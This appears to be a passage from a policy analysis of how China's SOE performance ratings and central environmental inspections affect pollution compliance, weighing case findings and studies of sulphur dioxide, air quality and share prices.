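Only about one in seven of the leaders moved into government. The leaders' average age was about 56, and the official retirement age is 60. City Party secretaries who were too old for promotion responded little to the water-quality targets of the 2000s, and many SOE leaders may be in a similar position. They still have reasons to avoid disgrace, but less to gain from an excellent environmental record.

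In *Beyond Ownership*, Milhaupt and Zheng also challenge the argument, contending that the Chinese state has less control over SOEs, and more over private firms, than ownership suggests. The difference in control may therefore be too small to produce a large difference in compliance. Brødsgaard (2012) likewise found that the heads of large state groups had gained unusual independence from government agencies, even though the Party still appointed them.

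Even if the state had complete control of its firms, managers would still pollute when it rewarded profit and overlooked pollution. Eaton and Kostka's argument therefore does not require the state to have lost control, and the dispute depends largely on what SASAC now rewards.

### How SASAC rates managers now

SASAC's evaluations already included some environmental measures in the period that Eaton and Kostka's interviews cover, and SASAC has added others since. The table follows Leutert and Zhu's account, except for the 2019 entry.

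| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 2009 | SOE leaders gain credit for beating energy and emissions targets and lose points for missing them |
| 2014 | One major environmental violation can rule out a good rating for a firm and its leaders |
| 2019 | New rules list energy saving and environmental protection among the measures |
| 2022 | Carbon reduction becomes part of leaders' ratings, and firms that significantly falsify environmental data face sanctions |

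For 2022 to 2024, SASAC also set specific energy and carbon indicators for 72 central SOEs with relatively high energy use and emissions. An earlier draft of the 2022 rules, summarised in the IEA's *Rules for supervision and administration of central SOEs energy conservation*, sorted firms by energy use and emissions of the main pollutants.

Profit has remained central to the evaluation of SOE leaders. The 2019 rules list the environment alongside financial returns, efficiency, innovation, international presence and risk control, according to China Daily's *China renews evaluation methods for SOE leaders*. In the same year, the magazine *Finance World* (2019) reported, firms could earn bonus points by setting and meeting a target of at least 7 per cent growth in net profit, or a record profit. Pay also depends on the ratings. Under the 2016 rules, Zhejiang Online reported, a leader could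 receive an end-of-term bonus of up to 30 per cent of total salary for that term.

Hove (2026), in *Chinese State-Owned Enterprises and Decarbonization*, a memo based on interviews and an expert workshop, puts the weight of two green measures, low-carbon development and green transition, at "around 20% of total points each". The wording could mean that the two together count for 20 per cent or 40 per cent, and Hove gives no source for the figure.

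SASAC's rules, as Leutert and Zhu describe them, support neither reading, because they refer to rewards, deductions and a veto rather than a fixed share of points. Hove may be reporting what managers at particular firms said about their own scorecards. The memo's claim that State Grid ranks above most provincial governors is also questionable, since Leutert and Zhu include State Grid among the firms whose heads have vice-ministerial rank. The 20 per cent figure is best treated as an informed estimate.

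Suppose a firm can earn 80 points for financial and other results and 20 for green measures. The 20 per cent weight would not necessarily change a manager's decisions, because its effect depends on how many points the manager can lose by polluting.

| | Runs scrubbers properly | Saves money on scrubbers |
|---|---|---|
| Financial and other results (out of 80) | 66 | 70 |
| Green measures (out of 20) | 18 | 16 |
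| Total | 84 | 86 |

A manager who spends less on scrubbers gets a better rating, because the green score barely falls. Hove suggests that this is a real problem. The targets are vague, and firms can score well by taking the easiest steps.

The veto introduced in 2014 could be much more powerful. If a major violation reduced the second manager's score from 86 to zero, cutting corners would lower the manager's expected score once the chance of a veto exceeded 2 in 86, or about 2.3 per cent. But SASAC would have to be willing to use the veto. Hove reports that the largest SOEs always receive high ratings, and that officials at all levels may adjust the scores to avoid embarrassing the Party and its leading firms. If that is true, their managers have little reason to fear a veto.

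Green points also measure something other than compliance with pollution law. Twelve central SOEs owned half of China's wind and solar capacity in 2022, and Hove notes that wind and solar have often been their main source of profit in recent years. A power company could earn green points for wind farms it would have built anyway, while an old coal plant in the same group kept exceeding its sulphur limit.

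Rewards for lower emissions can encourage cheating. In 2014, the government named the five major power companies for faking their sulphur data. By then, SASAC had spent five years rewarding firms for meeting emissions targets. The 2022 rules include sanctions for falsified data, but these also depend on someone catching the firm.

There is some evidence that the ratings affect behaviour. SOE leaders told Hove that they did not want to score below a close competitor. Interviews with officials at Huaneng suggest that the company wanted the extra points for saving energy and developing clean power, and wanted to avoid being summoned for questioning if its subsidiaries did too little.

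Managers have also become more willing to give up profit for policy goals. According to Hove, many SOEs wanted investments to return about 10 per cent a year before 2015, but they may now accept 3 or 4 per cent. This supports the view that the state can direct its firms when it chooses to.

The state has many goals besides clean air. After power shortages in 2021 and 2022, provincial officials pushed for a large expansion of coal power, and Xi called for an absolute guarantee against blackouts. A manager who keeps a dirty plant running to prevent a blackout may be following the state's instructions more closely than one who shuts it down for repairs.

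The ratings system is less useful for local SOEs. Hove reports that SASAC's local counterparts have not introduced similar environmental measures for the firms they own. The national leadership has also put pressure on central SOEs that does not depend on SASAC's scores, including lifetime liability for executives and inspections of the companies.

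## How the central inspections work

SASAC owns the central SOEs it rates, so it has a stake in their profits. Central environmental inspections add a second assessment, by a team that the national leadership sends to a province, ministry or central SOE for about a month. The team checks whether the people in charge have carried out environmental policy. The rules give it no power to fine anyone, but it gathers evidence and passes it to bodies that can discipline officials, prosecute them or block their promotion.

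### From firms to officials

The Party's central reform group approved a trial plan for the inspections in July 2015. The government never officially released the plan, according to *new central environmental inspection rules*, a summary by the consultancy China Policy. A month later the leadership issued rules that made officials liable for environmental damage even after they had left their posts.

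Earlier inspections had concentrated on particular industries, policies or regions. According to an inspection official cited in China Youth Daily (刘, 张 and 董, 2021), these had disappointed because local leaders took the visits seriously but it was never clear who had to fix the problems. The new teams therefore inspected provincial Party committees and governments. *Authoritarian environmentalism 2.0* (Xiang and Lo, 2024) quotes a local official who described officials as the targets and added that "what the companies do is secondary."

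The first team went to Hebei, the steelmaking province around Beijing, in December 2015. It published a finding that the province's former Party leader had not taken environmental protection seriously between 2013 and July 2015. The team based this on interviews with Hebei officials. Public criticism of someone so senior was unusual, although he had already left the post.

### Why a team can overcome rank

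A team has about thirty members, according to Xiang and Lo. Most come from the environment ministry's regional inspection offices, the successors to the old supervision centres. The staff are therefore much the same kind of people as before, but they now have a more powerful leader and report to a more powerful body.

The 2019 inspection rules required the head of a team to be a serving or recently retired official of provincial or ministerial rank. The 2025 regulations, which replaced them, require full ministerial rank. The Party's Organization Department vets each candidate, and the leadership appoints heads for one assignment at a time. The 2019 rules also barred team members from inspecting places or bodies where they had a conflict of interest.

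A team head of full ministerial rank is equal in rank to a provincial governor and, if Leutert and Zhu are right about SOE ranks, one step above the heads of the largest central SOEs. But a governor does not have to obey someone of equal rank, so the team's backing matters more than its head's rank. The inspections' leading group works under the Politburo and its Standing Committee, the Party's top decision-making bodies, as the inspection office explained in 2025. Each report on a province goes to this group and then to the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, for approval. The Organization Department uses the results when deciding on promotions.

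Governors risked little by ignoring an environmental bureau, but if they ignore an inspection team, it may report badly on them to the people who decide their next jobs. The heads of central SOEs face the same risk, except perhaps those close to retirement.

### One inspection from start to finish

The team begins preparing about two months before it arrives, asking central departments what they know about the province and looking for leads. For *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, Karplus and Wu (2019) asked officials and power-plant operators in Hubei and Shandong how much notice they had received in the first round. The earliest warning came six weeks ahead, but most learned of the inspection only a few days before it began.

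An inspection team stayed in Guizhou, a south-western province, from 5 December 2021 to 5 January 2022. During a visit, inspectors interview leaders one at a time, copy files and minutes, sit in on meetings, and visit cities and factories. They can also summon officials to explain a problem. In April 2021, inspectors in Chongzuo, Guangxi, took a vice-mayor to a residential area beside a foul pond and asked whether he could smell it, and he said he could. The city had filled in polluted ponds without building sewers to keep the waste out, so new polluted ponds had formed nearby.

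Residents can complain to the team by telephone or post. In Guizhou they made 2,307 complaints, or about 70 a day. The team passes complaints to the local authorities, which must investigate and report back while the inspectors are still in the province, even if the complaint is about a factory they have ignored for years.

After leaving, the team writes a report and discusses it with the province before the leadership approves it. Guizhou received its findings on 18 March 2022, ten weeks after the visit ended. Chongqing waited three and a half months for its first-round findings in 2017.

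The team also lists cases in which officials may have neglected their duty, with the evidence for each. It sends the cases and evidence to the province and, depending on who is involved, to the Party's discipline commission, the Organization Department or SASAC's Party committee. Suspected crimes go to investigators or the courts, and claims for environmental damage go to the provincial government.

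The province then writes a correction plan that gives each problem a deadline and a responsible body. According to Guizhou's correction report, the province had closed 2,291 of the 2,307 complaints by the end of May 2023 but completed only 30 of its correction tasks, with the rest in progress. Correction tasks such as building a new sewage system take years, while a complaint about a noisy workshop can be settled in days.

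The province decides when a task is complete, though the central office makes spot checks. This is a serious weakness. First-round inspectors told Anhui province to deal with illegal hotels and housing around Taiping Lake, a protected wetland. Local officials signed off some projects as corrected when they were not. In 2021 the second-round team found 30 illegal projects still inside the wetland and concluded that the province's own checks had been a formality.

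Return visits are meant to catch this kind of deception. By mid-2019 teams had gone back to 20 provinces. A team returned to Guizhou for a month in November 2018. According to the province's account, the findings were delivered in May 2019, five months after the team left.

### What the first round's totals suggest

The first round covered all 31 mainland provinces by the end of 2017. The table compares Karplus and Wu's totals for that round with later totals that include the return visits. The later totals come from 刘 and colleagues and from Hou's *New guideline bolsters green inspections* (2025).

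| | First round | First round and return visits |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | over 135,000 | over 212,000 |
| Firms punished | over 29,000 | over 40,000 |
| Total fines | 1.4 billion yuan | 2.46 billion yuan |
| Average fine per firm | about 48,000 yuan | about 60,000 yuan |
| People detained | 1,527 | 2,264 |
| Officials held accountable | almost 18,000 | 4,218 |

The first-round average of 48,000 yuan is close to the ordinary fines that had given firms little reason to comply. Some fines may have been much larger than the average, and some of the firms may have received a shutdown order instead of a fine. Even so, fines of this size cannot have been the main source of pressure.

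The number of officials, almost 18,000, is more striking. It works out to about 580 per province, or six for every ten firms punished. This fits the aim of making local leaders fear for their careers so that they would use the powers they already had over firms.

Under the liability rules for officials, which the leadership revised in August 2026, however, being "held accountable" can mean anything from a reminder or a written self-criticism to removal from a post and formal Party sanctions. The totals do not show how many of the 18,000 suffered real damage to their careers.

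The two totals for officials must also cover different things, because the figure for the longer period is less than a quarter of the other. The smaller number may include only officials punished in cases that the teams formally referred, while the larger one includes those local governments punished during the visits. If so, provinces chose most of the officials who were punished, and they had a reason to choose junior ones.

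Xiang and Lo report from ministry figures that complaints fell by 60 per cent in the second round, while the numbers of firms penalised and officials held accountable each fell by nearly 70 per cent. Provinces may have had fewer serious problems left, or the teams may have become less severe, but the totals don't distinguish between these explanations.

### The first central SOEs

The 2019 rules extended the inspections to central SOEs whose business has a large effect on the environment. On 10 July 2019, the ministry announced that a team had begun work at China Minmetals, a mining and metals group, according to the trade news service SteelHome (2019). Another central SOE, China National Chemical Corporation (ChemChina), was in the same batch.

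The ministry published the findings ten months later. They confirm in detail much of what Eaton and Kostka's interviewees had described. Hou (2020), in *2 SOEs rebuked for poor efforts on environment*, reports that 65 ChemChina subsidiaries had received 287 environmental penalties since 2013, including 40 at a single company. The subsidiaries told headquarters about only 36 of the penalties. Headquarters could not have disciplined managers for the other 251, but it also did not try to find out about them.

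One ChemChina company in Shenyang had received nine fines totalling 2.2 million yuan. It refused to pay and tried to pass the punishment to a third party. The fines averaged about 244,000 yuan, several times the usual amount, but the local authorities had failed to collect them. Another ChemChina subsidiary let five of its companies make substandard diesel, and in 2018 they sold more than 800,000 tonnes of it.

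Minmetals subsidiaries had received over 120 penalties since 2015, and some refused to cooperate with local regulators. One subsidiary left the environment out of its performance ratings and rewarded mines that extracted too much. According to Asian Metal's *Central ecological environment protection supervision office* (2020), Minmetals also let two rare-earth companies start building before they had approval. It then gave them production targets above the approved limits. The parent company's targets pushed its subsidiaries to break the law, which is central protectionism inside a company.

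Hou mentions some improvements, including more than 3 billion yuan that ChemChina had spent on over 900 environmental projects since 2017, but does not mention any manager losing a job. Ma Jun, who runs the organisation that supplied most of Eaton and Kostka's violation records, told Hou that the status of central SOEs often obstructs local regulators, and that inspections led by such senior officials could help overcome this.

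### The tailings pond beside the Yangtze

In 2021 a team inspected China Nonferrous Metal Mining, another central SOE. The group's correction plan quotes the findings and sets out a response to each, so readers can follow this case further than the first two.

The most serious problem was at the Fengshan copper mine in Hubei, which belongs to the group's subsidiary Daye. The mine stored its tailings, the waste left after processing ore, in a pond about 800 metres from the Yangtze. Daye never built the 2,550-metre drainage ditch that a 2012 environmental assessment had required to keep rain out of the pond. Rain filled the pond, and 2.79 million cubic metres of wastewater flowed into the river in 2020. For each tonne of product, the mine discharged almost three and a half times the permitted volume.

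From 2017, local officials summoned Daye or wrote to it seven times about pollution at its smelter. Daye had promised to upgrade the smelter's wastewater treatment by the end of 2018. Instead it added chemicals to a settling tank and used an unlined ditch as a treatment pool.

The group's head office was partly responsible for the pollution. In 2020 a zinc plant was discharging wastewater with up to 65.1 milligrams of nitrogen per litre, when the limit was 30. The plant's parent company asked head office to approve an upgrade, but head office objected to the cost and suggested diluting the waste with more water. At the peak concentration, adding about 1.2 litres of clean water to each litre of wastewater would have met the limit, but the same amount of nitrogen would have reached the environment.

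The inspectors also found that staff and a contractor at one zinc plant had altered monitoring data more than 100 times in 2021, sometimes by pouring clean water into the sampling bucket. The authorities had caught the same plant tampering in 2016 and detained those responsible. The inspectors found that the group itself had reported a 46 per cent fall in energy use for 2019, when its use had risen by 3.3 per cent. The group used 782,800 tonnes of coal equivalent in 2019, so to show that fall it would have had to raise the 2018 figure from about 758,000 tonnes to about 1.45 million.

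The plan lists 184 measures for 22 problems. Daye's account of the completed work gives these results:

| Problem | What Daye reports |
|---|---|
| Tailings pond at Fengshan | Stopped the mine on 10 September 2021, built 3,150 metres of ditch and closed the pond in 2024 |
| Fumes and wastewater at the smelter | Rebuilt the treatment systems and cut the main air pollutants to less than half the strictest limits |
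| Foundry near homes, whose move Daye had postponed five times | Stopped production in September 2021 and handed over the land in June 2022 |
| Illegal ore processing at a closed mine | Demolished the plant in September 2021 |

These are the company's own claims, though the local government separately announced the pond's closure. The dates suggest that the inspection prompted Daye to act, since the company had gone without the ditch for nine years but stopped the mine while the inspection team was still at work.

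Much less is recorded about punishment. The plan set April 2022 as the deadline for punishing those responsible for the pond and for the seven ignored warnings, but did not name them. Daye's account describes ditches and treatment plants but does not cover what happened to any manager. The group did raise the weight of safety and the environment in its ratings of subsidiary heads, from 3–5 points to 8–10.

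### What the ministry chooses to publish

The regulations require the main contents of each report and correction plan to be published, and let the teams publicise individual cases with their superiors' approval. The full reports stay secret. Discipline rules forbid inspectors to release findings or give interviews without permission, and a newer version also bars them from publicly expressing their own views.

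Individual findings are still good evidence that a violation occurred. They include dates, volumes and locations that the company could dispute, and the state has little reason to invent embarrassing stories about its own firms. China Nonferrous repeated the findings in its plan and spent money correcting the problems.

The cases are much weaker evidence of how common such violations are. The ministry may publicise the worst cases, the easiest to explain or the least politically awkward. A central SOE that never appears may have broken no rules, its case may be too sensitive to publicise, or no team may have visited. The cases also don't allow a comparison with private firms.

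Complaints have a similar problem, because the inspected body investigates them. In a province, the investigator is usually the local bureau, but at a central SOE it can be the company itself. China Nonferrous received 23 complaints during its inspection, compared with Guizhou's 2,307. One person complained that a 2017 dam failure at a Daye mine had left farmland flooded. The group's complaint log lists the claim as untrue, based on a damage assessment that placed the land outside the area the tailings had covered. That may be correct, but the log is the only account available to the public.

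Figures for completed corrections need the most caution. China Nonferrous had reported fixing more than 95 per cent of the 654 problems its own checks had found since 2019. Inspectors checked 41 that it listed as fixed and found that 14 were not. The inspectors may have picked suspicious cases, but if the sample was typical, about 200 of the problems reported as fixed were not.

Progress figures can mislead even when they are reported honestly. Chongqing reported overall progress of over 93 per cent by the end of 2017, but the same report shows that the city had dealt with 91 of 115 specific problems (79 per cent) and completed 32 of 37 broader measures (86 per cent). The overall figure may include credit for unfinished work.

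### Three rounds by August 2026

On 13 August 2026 the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, announced that inspectors had covered every mainland province for a third time. Xinhua reported that they had publicised 349 cases, assigned 6,475 correction tasks and handled 380,000 complaints. Huang said that the most flagrant violations had become much rarer, but the reported totals do not measure pollution.

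The totals appear to cover the whole period from December 2015 to August 2026, because the news site 中国网 gives them right after describing the three rounds since the Hebei trial, and the number of complaints fits that period. The table combines the official totals with the 60 per cent fall that Xiang and Lo report.

| Round | Began | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| First, with return visits | December 2015 | about 212,000 |
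| Second | July 2019 | about 85,000, if 60 per cent lower |
| Third | November 2023 | about 83,000, the remainder |

If all 380,000 complaints had come from the third round, complaints would have risen more than fourfold since the second. Xiang and Lo give a lower total of 228,000 for the first two rounds, which would fit if it excludes the return visits. It is less clear whether the August totals include inspections of central SOEs, because Huang tied those totals to the coverage of provinces.

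The rules became firmer over the same decade. The 2019 rules were the first Party regulations on environmental protection. The 2025 regulations carry the authority of the Central Committee and the State Council themselves, and require a separate group to review each report, which makes it harder for one team leader to drop a finding. According to Xinhua, the Ecological and Environmental Code includes provisions on the inspections, so they now have a basis in national statute as well as Party rules.

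The 2025 regulations provide for an inspection of every province within each five-year term of the Central Committee. They also provide for inspections of central SOEs and ministries but don't guarantee that each one will be inspected, so the head of a central SOE may never face an inspection. Provinces run a second tier of inspections, which covers the firms they own. A provincial government that wants to protect its own steelworks therefore has some control over who inspects them.

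Under rules from May 2026, the leading group behind the inspections also organises the rating of provincial leaders on environmental results. SOEs do not face this rating. The revised liability rules do cover SOE leaders, including those of subsidiaries, but only "by reference", which leaves room for interpretation.

The latest batch of inspections began in October 2026. Xinhua reports that two teams are spending a month at the housing and agriculture ministries, while three others are spending about two weeks investigating pollution in caves, sinkholes and valleys across seven provinces. The batch includes no central SOEs. The ministry visits also depend on the Party's backing, since the environment ministry does not outrank either of the other two.

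Inspectors first examined national agencies in the second round, when they looked mainly at whether the energy and forestry agencies' policies matched environmental goals. The 2025 regulations also make the environment ministry subject to inspection. The ministry houses the inspection office and supplies most of the teams' members, so inspecting it would test the system's independence more than any other inspection.

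Before the October visits, the inspection office wrote to the ministries and provinces involved. It repeated a ban on blanket shutdowns and told them not to punish officials carelessly or as a substitute for fixing the problem.

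## What the inspections changed

Researchers have measured the inspections' effect on pollution with air monitors near power plants and in cities. Others have studied polluting companies' share prices and environmental spending. The air studies all find some improvement when the inspection teams arrived, but they differ on how much of it lasted. Some evidence also suggests that pollution returned sooner around higher-ranking SOEs.

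### Sulphur dioxide around coal power plants

*Dynamic responses of SO2 pollution to China's environmental inspections* (Karplus and Wu, 2023) is the most detailed study and covers the first round of inspections. Sulphur dioxide near coal power plants was 25 to 52 per cent lower during the visits. After the inspectors left, 54 to 62 per cent of that reduction disappeared.

If the concentration near a plant was 100 before the visit, it would have fallen to between 48 and 75, then risen to between 76 and 91. More than half of the improvement was temporary, but these figures imply that some of it lasted for as long as the researchers measured it.

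Karplus and Wu used a staggered difference-in-differences design. Inspection teams reached different provinces at different times in 2016 and 2017, so each week the cities without inspectors could serve as the comparison group. The comparison would be misleading if Beijing had sent teams first to places where pollution was about to fall anyway. That seems unlikely, because the teams visited every province regardless of its record, and officials kept the order secret until shortly beforehand.

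A 2020 draft by Karplus and Wu gives more detail about the data, which cover 973 plants in 89 cities across six provinces. The sulphur dioxide readings come from the public air monitor nearest to each plant, so power companies could not improve them by tampering with their own smokestack monitors. Nearby factories also affect the public readings, but in Henan, where the researchers had smokestack readings as well, the two moved closely together.

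The draft's estimates are earlier than the published ones, but they show the timing. The table converts them from a logarithmic scale.

| Period | Change in sulphur dioxide near plants |
|---|---|
| Six weeks before the visit | −5% |
| During the visit | −22% |
| First 12 weeks afterwards | −16% |
| Next 12 weeks | −9% |
| Weeks 24 to 36 | +3% |

The first and last figures could be due to chance. In this version the whole improvement had disappeared within about six months, a bleaker result than the published one. Wu's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Local official and polluter accountability in China's environmental inspections*, puts the fall during visits at 35 to 39 per cent. The size of the effect depends on the method, but all three versions show a large fall followed by a rebound.

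### How the plants did it

About 80 per cent of the plants already had a scrubber, which takes more than a month to build. The managers' main options were to run the equipment they owned or to burn less coal.

To estimate how much plants cut output, Karplus and Wu used nitrogen oxide emissions, which rise and fall with the amount of fuel burned. They included only the 769 plants that had no equipment for removing these gases. Output seems to have fallen by 3 to 7 per cent during the visits. That is too little to explain the fall in sulphur dioxide, so plants must also have run their scrubbers more. Afterwards output rose 3 to 6 per cent above its usual level for several months, probably because plants had annual production quotas to meet. Vehicles emit nitrogen oxides too, so these figures are approximate.

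The change in behaviour may have been quite small. A hypothetical plant might produce 100 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a week and have a scrubber that captures 90 per cent of the gas when it is on.

| | Before the visit | During the visit |
|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide produced | 100 tonnes | 95 tonnes |
| Share of time the scrubber runs | 70% | 78% |
| Sulphur dioxide emitted | 37 tonnes | 28 tonnes |

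The plant's emissions fall by almost a quarter, although it has bought nothing and has cut output by only 5 per cent. It can reverse both changes as soon as the inspectors leave.

Karplus and Wu used this pattern to work out why plants had been polluting. In their 2019 working paper, they set out three possible obstacles: managers may not have realised that pollution mattered, may not have known how to reduce it, or may have had too little reason to do so. Awareness alone would not enable a plant to clean up. If the inspectors had taught managers how to cut pollution, it should have fallen and stayed low, because managers would not forget the lesson in a few months. A fall followed by a rebound suggests weak incentives.

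The cost of running a scrubber supports this explanation. Karplus and Wu cite an estimate that it is about a quarter of a generator's profit margin. Running the scrubber properly for a one-month inspection would therefore cost a plant about 2 per cent of its annual profit, compared with about 25 per cent for the whole year. A manager who expected little scrutiny in the other eleven months had a financial reason to switch it off.

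Part of the improvement lasted, according to published estimates. Plants may have learned something from the inspections, or they may still have feared punishment. But ignorance cannot have been the main problem at plants that cut their pollution within weeks using equipment they already had.

The environment ministry could have seen the rebound, because it received automatic readings from air monitors. Karplus and Wu suggest that the central government may have chosen temporary inspections to avoid intruding permanently on local governments' authority, to learn about local problems, or to show effort and direct blame at local officials. They cannot tell from their data which of these motives applied. Managers had little reason to plan for another visit, since the government announced that it would repeat the inspections only after the first round was over.

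Sulphur dioxide did fall over the longer period from 2015 to 2018. The draft attributes the decline to stricter emission standards for power plants and finds no sign that the inspections contributed.

### Whether higher-ranking state plants relapsed sooner

If rank protects a plant from the city's environmental protection bureau, the plant should return to polluting sooner after the central team leaves. To test this, Karplus and Wu grouped the plants by owner. Their "upper" SOEs answer to the central government or a province, and their "lower" SOEs answer to a city or county. Because the upper group includes provincial firms, the result does not apply to central SOEs alone.

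During the visits, ownership made little difference to the fall in sulphur dioxide, which was 22 per cent around upper SOEs, 20 per cent around lower SOEs and 23 per cent around private plants. A high rank did not seem to protect a plant from a team that reported to the national leadership.

A gap opened in the first 12 weeks after the teams left, when pollution was still 18 per cent below its starting level around other plants but only 13 per cent below it around upper SOEs. A gap that large would appear by chance about 7 per cent of the time, which doesn't meet the usual 5 per cent standard. After that period there was no significant difference.

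Karplus and Wu interpret the early gap as a sign that cities struggle to control firms that outrank them, which would fit the difficulties Eaton and Kostka's interviewees described. The draft's figures make this interpretation less certain. The next table shows the estimated change in pollution in the first 12 weeks after a visit, again converted from a logarithmic scale.

| Owner | Plants without scrubbers | Plants with scrubbers |
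|---|---|---|
| Upper SOE | −33% | −12% |
| Lower SOE | −20% | −15% |
| Private | −28% | −14% |

Among plants with scrubbers, the three groups are almost the same. The larger differences are between plants with and without scrubbers, and both private plants and upper SOEs show this pattern. Karplus and Wu suggest that regulators saw a scrubber as a sign of compliance and paid less attention to plants that had one. The gas is invisible, and outsiders cannot easily tell when a manager switches the scrubber off.

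The early gap between upper SOEs and other plants could therefore come from differences in equipment. The estimates would be consistent if nearly all upper SOEs and about two-thirds of the other plants had scrubbers, since the combined share would be close to the overall figure of 80 per cent. The draft does not report scrubber ownership by group, so this is only a possibility.

Lower SOEs may also have stayed cleaner for longer because they tend to be smaller than upper SOEs. Karplus and Wu found that, in every size group, plants with scrubbers relapsed faster than plants without them, and that the difference was greatest among the largest plants. They conclude that size alone cannot explain the gap between upper and lower SOEs. But they did not compare upper and lower SOEs of the same size, so size could still explain part of it.

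The monitor data may also miss real differences between state and private plants. The 89 cities had about five monitors each on average, or roughly 445 in total, while the study covers 973 plants, so many plants must have shared a monitor. If a state plant and a private plant stood near the same monitor, the data would show the same change for both, even if only one had cleaned up.

The evidence that the visits themselves had an effect is fairly strong, since plants under every type of owner show similar falls. The evidence that higher-ranking SOEs relapsed sooner is suggestive at best.

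### Why studies of city air disagree

Studies of citywide air quality give conflicting results, particularly for sulphur dioxide. They also measure PM10 and PM2.5 (airborne particles smaller than 10 and 2.5 micrometres across) and a general air quality index, in which a higher number means dirtier air.

| Study | Method | Sulphur dioxide | PM10 | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
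| Wu and Hu | Regression discontinuity | No effect | Fell | Short-lived |
| Lin and colleagues | Difference-in-differences | Fell | Fell | Lasting |
| Feng and colleagues | Both methods | Fell | Fell | Lasting for these two pollutants |

Wu and Hu (2019), in *Does the "Miracle Drug" of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?*, found that the air quality index improved briefly and that particles and carbon monoxide fell. They think officials concentrated on particles because their superiors assessed them mainly on PM10 and PM2.5, although this does not explain the fall in carbon monoxide. Officials similarly concentrated on chemical oxygen demand when national water targets focused on it. If Wu and Hu are right, specific pollution targets for local governments would work better than inspections.

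Lin, Long and Yi (2021), in *Has central environmental protection inspection improved air quality?*, used daily data from 291 cities and found that sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and both kinds of particles fell, while ozone rose and carbon monoxide did not change. They also drew on an in-depth interview, and concluded that the campaign made the gains sustainable by strengthening routine enforcement.

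Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, studied 285 cities from 2013 to 2019. They estimate that the index fell by about 2.7 points from an average of 79.5 when the inspectors arrived, an improvement of roughly 3 per cent that is only weakly significant. The index later rose again, but the falls in sulphur dioxide and PM10 lasted longer. The inspections reduced pollution in industrial cities and in central and eastern China, but not in other kinds of cities or in the west.

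Part of the disagreement may come from regression discontinuity, the method that Guojun He and colleagues used to compare factories upstream and downstream of river monitors. In the air studies, the dividing line is the date the inspectors arrived. Researchers fit a curve to the pollution readings over time and look for a sudden jump on that date. If the curve reaches 80 just before the date and restarts at 77 just after, the estimated effect is −3. This estimate is valid only if nothing else that affects pollution changed abruptly on the same day.

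The change in pollution on the day inspectors arrived is a poor measure of a response that began earlier. Some plant managers and officials had several weeks' notice, and Karplus and Wu's draft suggests that sulphur dioxide may have started falling before the teams arrived. In the invented example below, a city cleans up in two steps.

| | Sulphur dioxide concentration |
|---|---|
| Two months before the visit | 100 |
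| Day before the visit | 85 |
| First week of the visit | 80 |

A regression discontinuity estimate would show a fall of only about 5 points, which might be too small to distinguish from ordinary daily variation. A comparison with the level two months earlier would show a fall of 20 points, provided pollution in other cities stayed the same. Early preparation could therefore explain why Wu and Hu found no effect on sulphur dioxide.

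The location of the monitors may also matter. Karplus and Wu used the monitors nearest to coal power plants, where a change in scrubber use should have the greatest effect. A citywide average also includes monitors far from any power plant, so a fall in pollution near the plants could be hard to see in the average for a large city.

Another problem is that Feng and colleagues used an eighth-order polynomial, a curve flexible enough to bend up to seven times. Such curves can behave erratically near a dividing line and produce jumps that are not real.

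In Feng and colleagues' own checks, the same method found that the maximum temperature, the chance of rain and both measures of wind speed also changed abruptly when the inspectors arrived. The inspections could not have caused this, so either the visits coincided with a change in the weather or the curve was creating false jumps. Feng and colleagues adjusted for the weather and judged that the method's assumptions broadly held, but the method failed four of seven checks, so the drop of 2.7 points is weak evidence by itself.

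Lasting effects are harder still to measure. By September 2017 the inspections had reached every mainland province, leaving no uninspected cities for comparison. Sulphur dioxide was also falling nationally because of stricter standards. A researcher who found cleaner air in 2018 could not easily tell how much of the improvement came from an inspection in 2016.

Karplus and Wu's result for sulphur dioxide during the visits is more convincing than Wu and Hu's, because it compares cities in the same weeks and allows for early preparation. None of these studies establishes how much of the fall lasted beyond the first year.

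### Whether repeated inspections work better

A manager who expects only one inspection can wait for it to end. If more visits are likely, cleaning up permanently may become cheaper than cleaning up temporarily for each one.

Shen, Wang and Zhang (2023), in *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance*, argue that repeated campaigns can have lasting effects because firms fear the next one. They used confidential firm-level ministry data from 2014 to 2018, including readings from automatic emission monitors. Before the inspections, firms that contributed more to their city's industrial output broke emission standards more often, other things being equal, but afterwards they did not. Shen and colleagues conclude that the threat of another inspection weakened large firms' bargaining power with the local bureau.

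This is evidence against a complete return to the old pattern, but it concerns differences between firms rather than overall pollution. Suppose a city's largest firm broke the standard on 20 days a year before the inspections and a small firm did so on 10. If each broke it on 15 days a year afterwards, the large firm's apparent privilege would have disappeared, but the two firms' combined total would still be 30.

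The emission readings may also be unreliable. A 2018 satellite comparison by Karplus and colleagues suggested that some power plants had falsified their readings when standards became stricter. If large firms hid violations better once the inspections began, the data would show the same change. The inspection study measures a firm's importance to its city, so it does not show whether SOEs behaved differently from large private firms.

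Wu found in a thesis that inspections had a weaker effect on pollution when teams returned to check on the first round's corrections. Wu suggests that plants had learned how serious the campaign was and adjusted their behaviour. But the effect may have lasted longer when inspectors on these return visits gave direct attention to plants that outranked the city government.

The two studies measure different things, so both could be right. Large firms might have lost some of their special treatment even as plants in general became less afraid of inspectors. How much a repeat inspection helps probably depends on what happened to firms that relapsed after the previous one. If nothing happened to them, another visit would give managers little reason to change.

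### Share prices and environmental spending

Share prices show which companies investors expected the inspections to hurt. Xie and Wang (2020), in *The Stock Market's Reaction to Strict Environmental Inspection*, studied about 800 listed companies in heavily polluting industries during the first large batch of inspections in 2016. One of the researchers works at the environment ministry's policy research centre.

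Researchers calculated how far each company's share returns in the days around the inspectors' arrival differed from what market movements would predict. They repeated the calculation for November 2016, when the inspectors began delivering their findings.

| Companies | 21 days around arrival | 31 days around arrival | 31 days around findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | −3.4% | −5.4% | −5.7% |
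| State-owned | −0.8% | −1.9% | −2.9% |
| Smaller half | −3.5% | −6.9% | −6.9% |
| Larger half | −1.0% | −0.9% | −2.0% |

Over the 31 days around the inspectors' arrival, a private company worth 10 billion yuan would have lost about 540 million yuan in value, and a state-owned one about 190 million. Investors must have been worried about something much more expensive than the first round's fines, such as lost production or the cost of new equipment.

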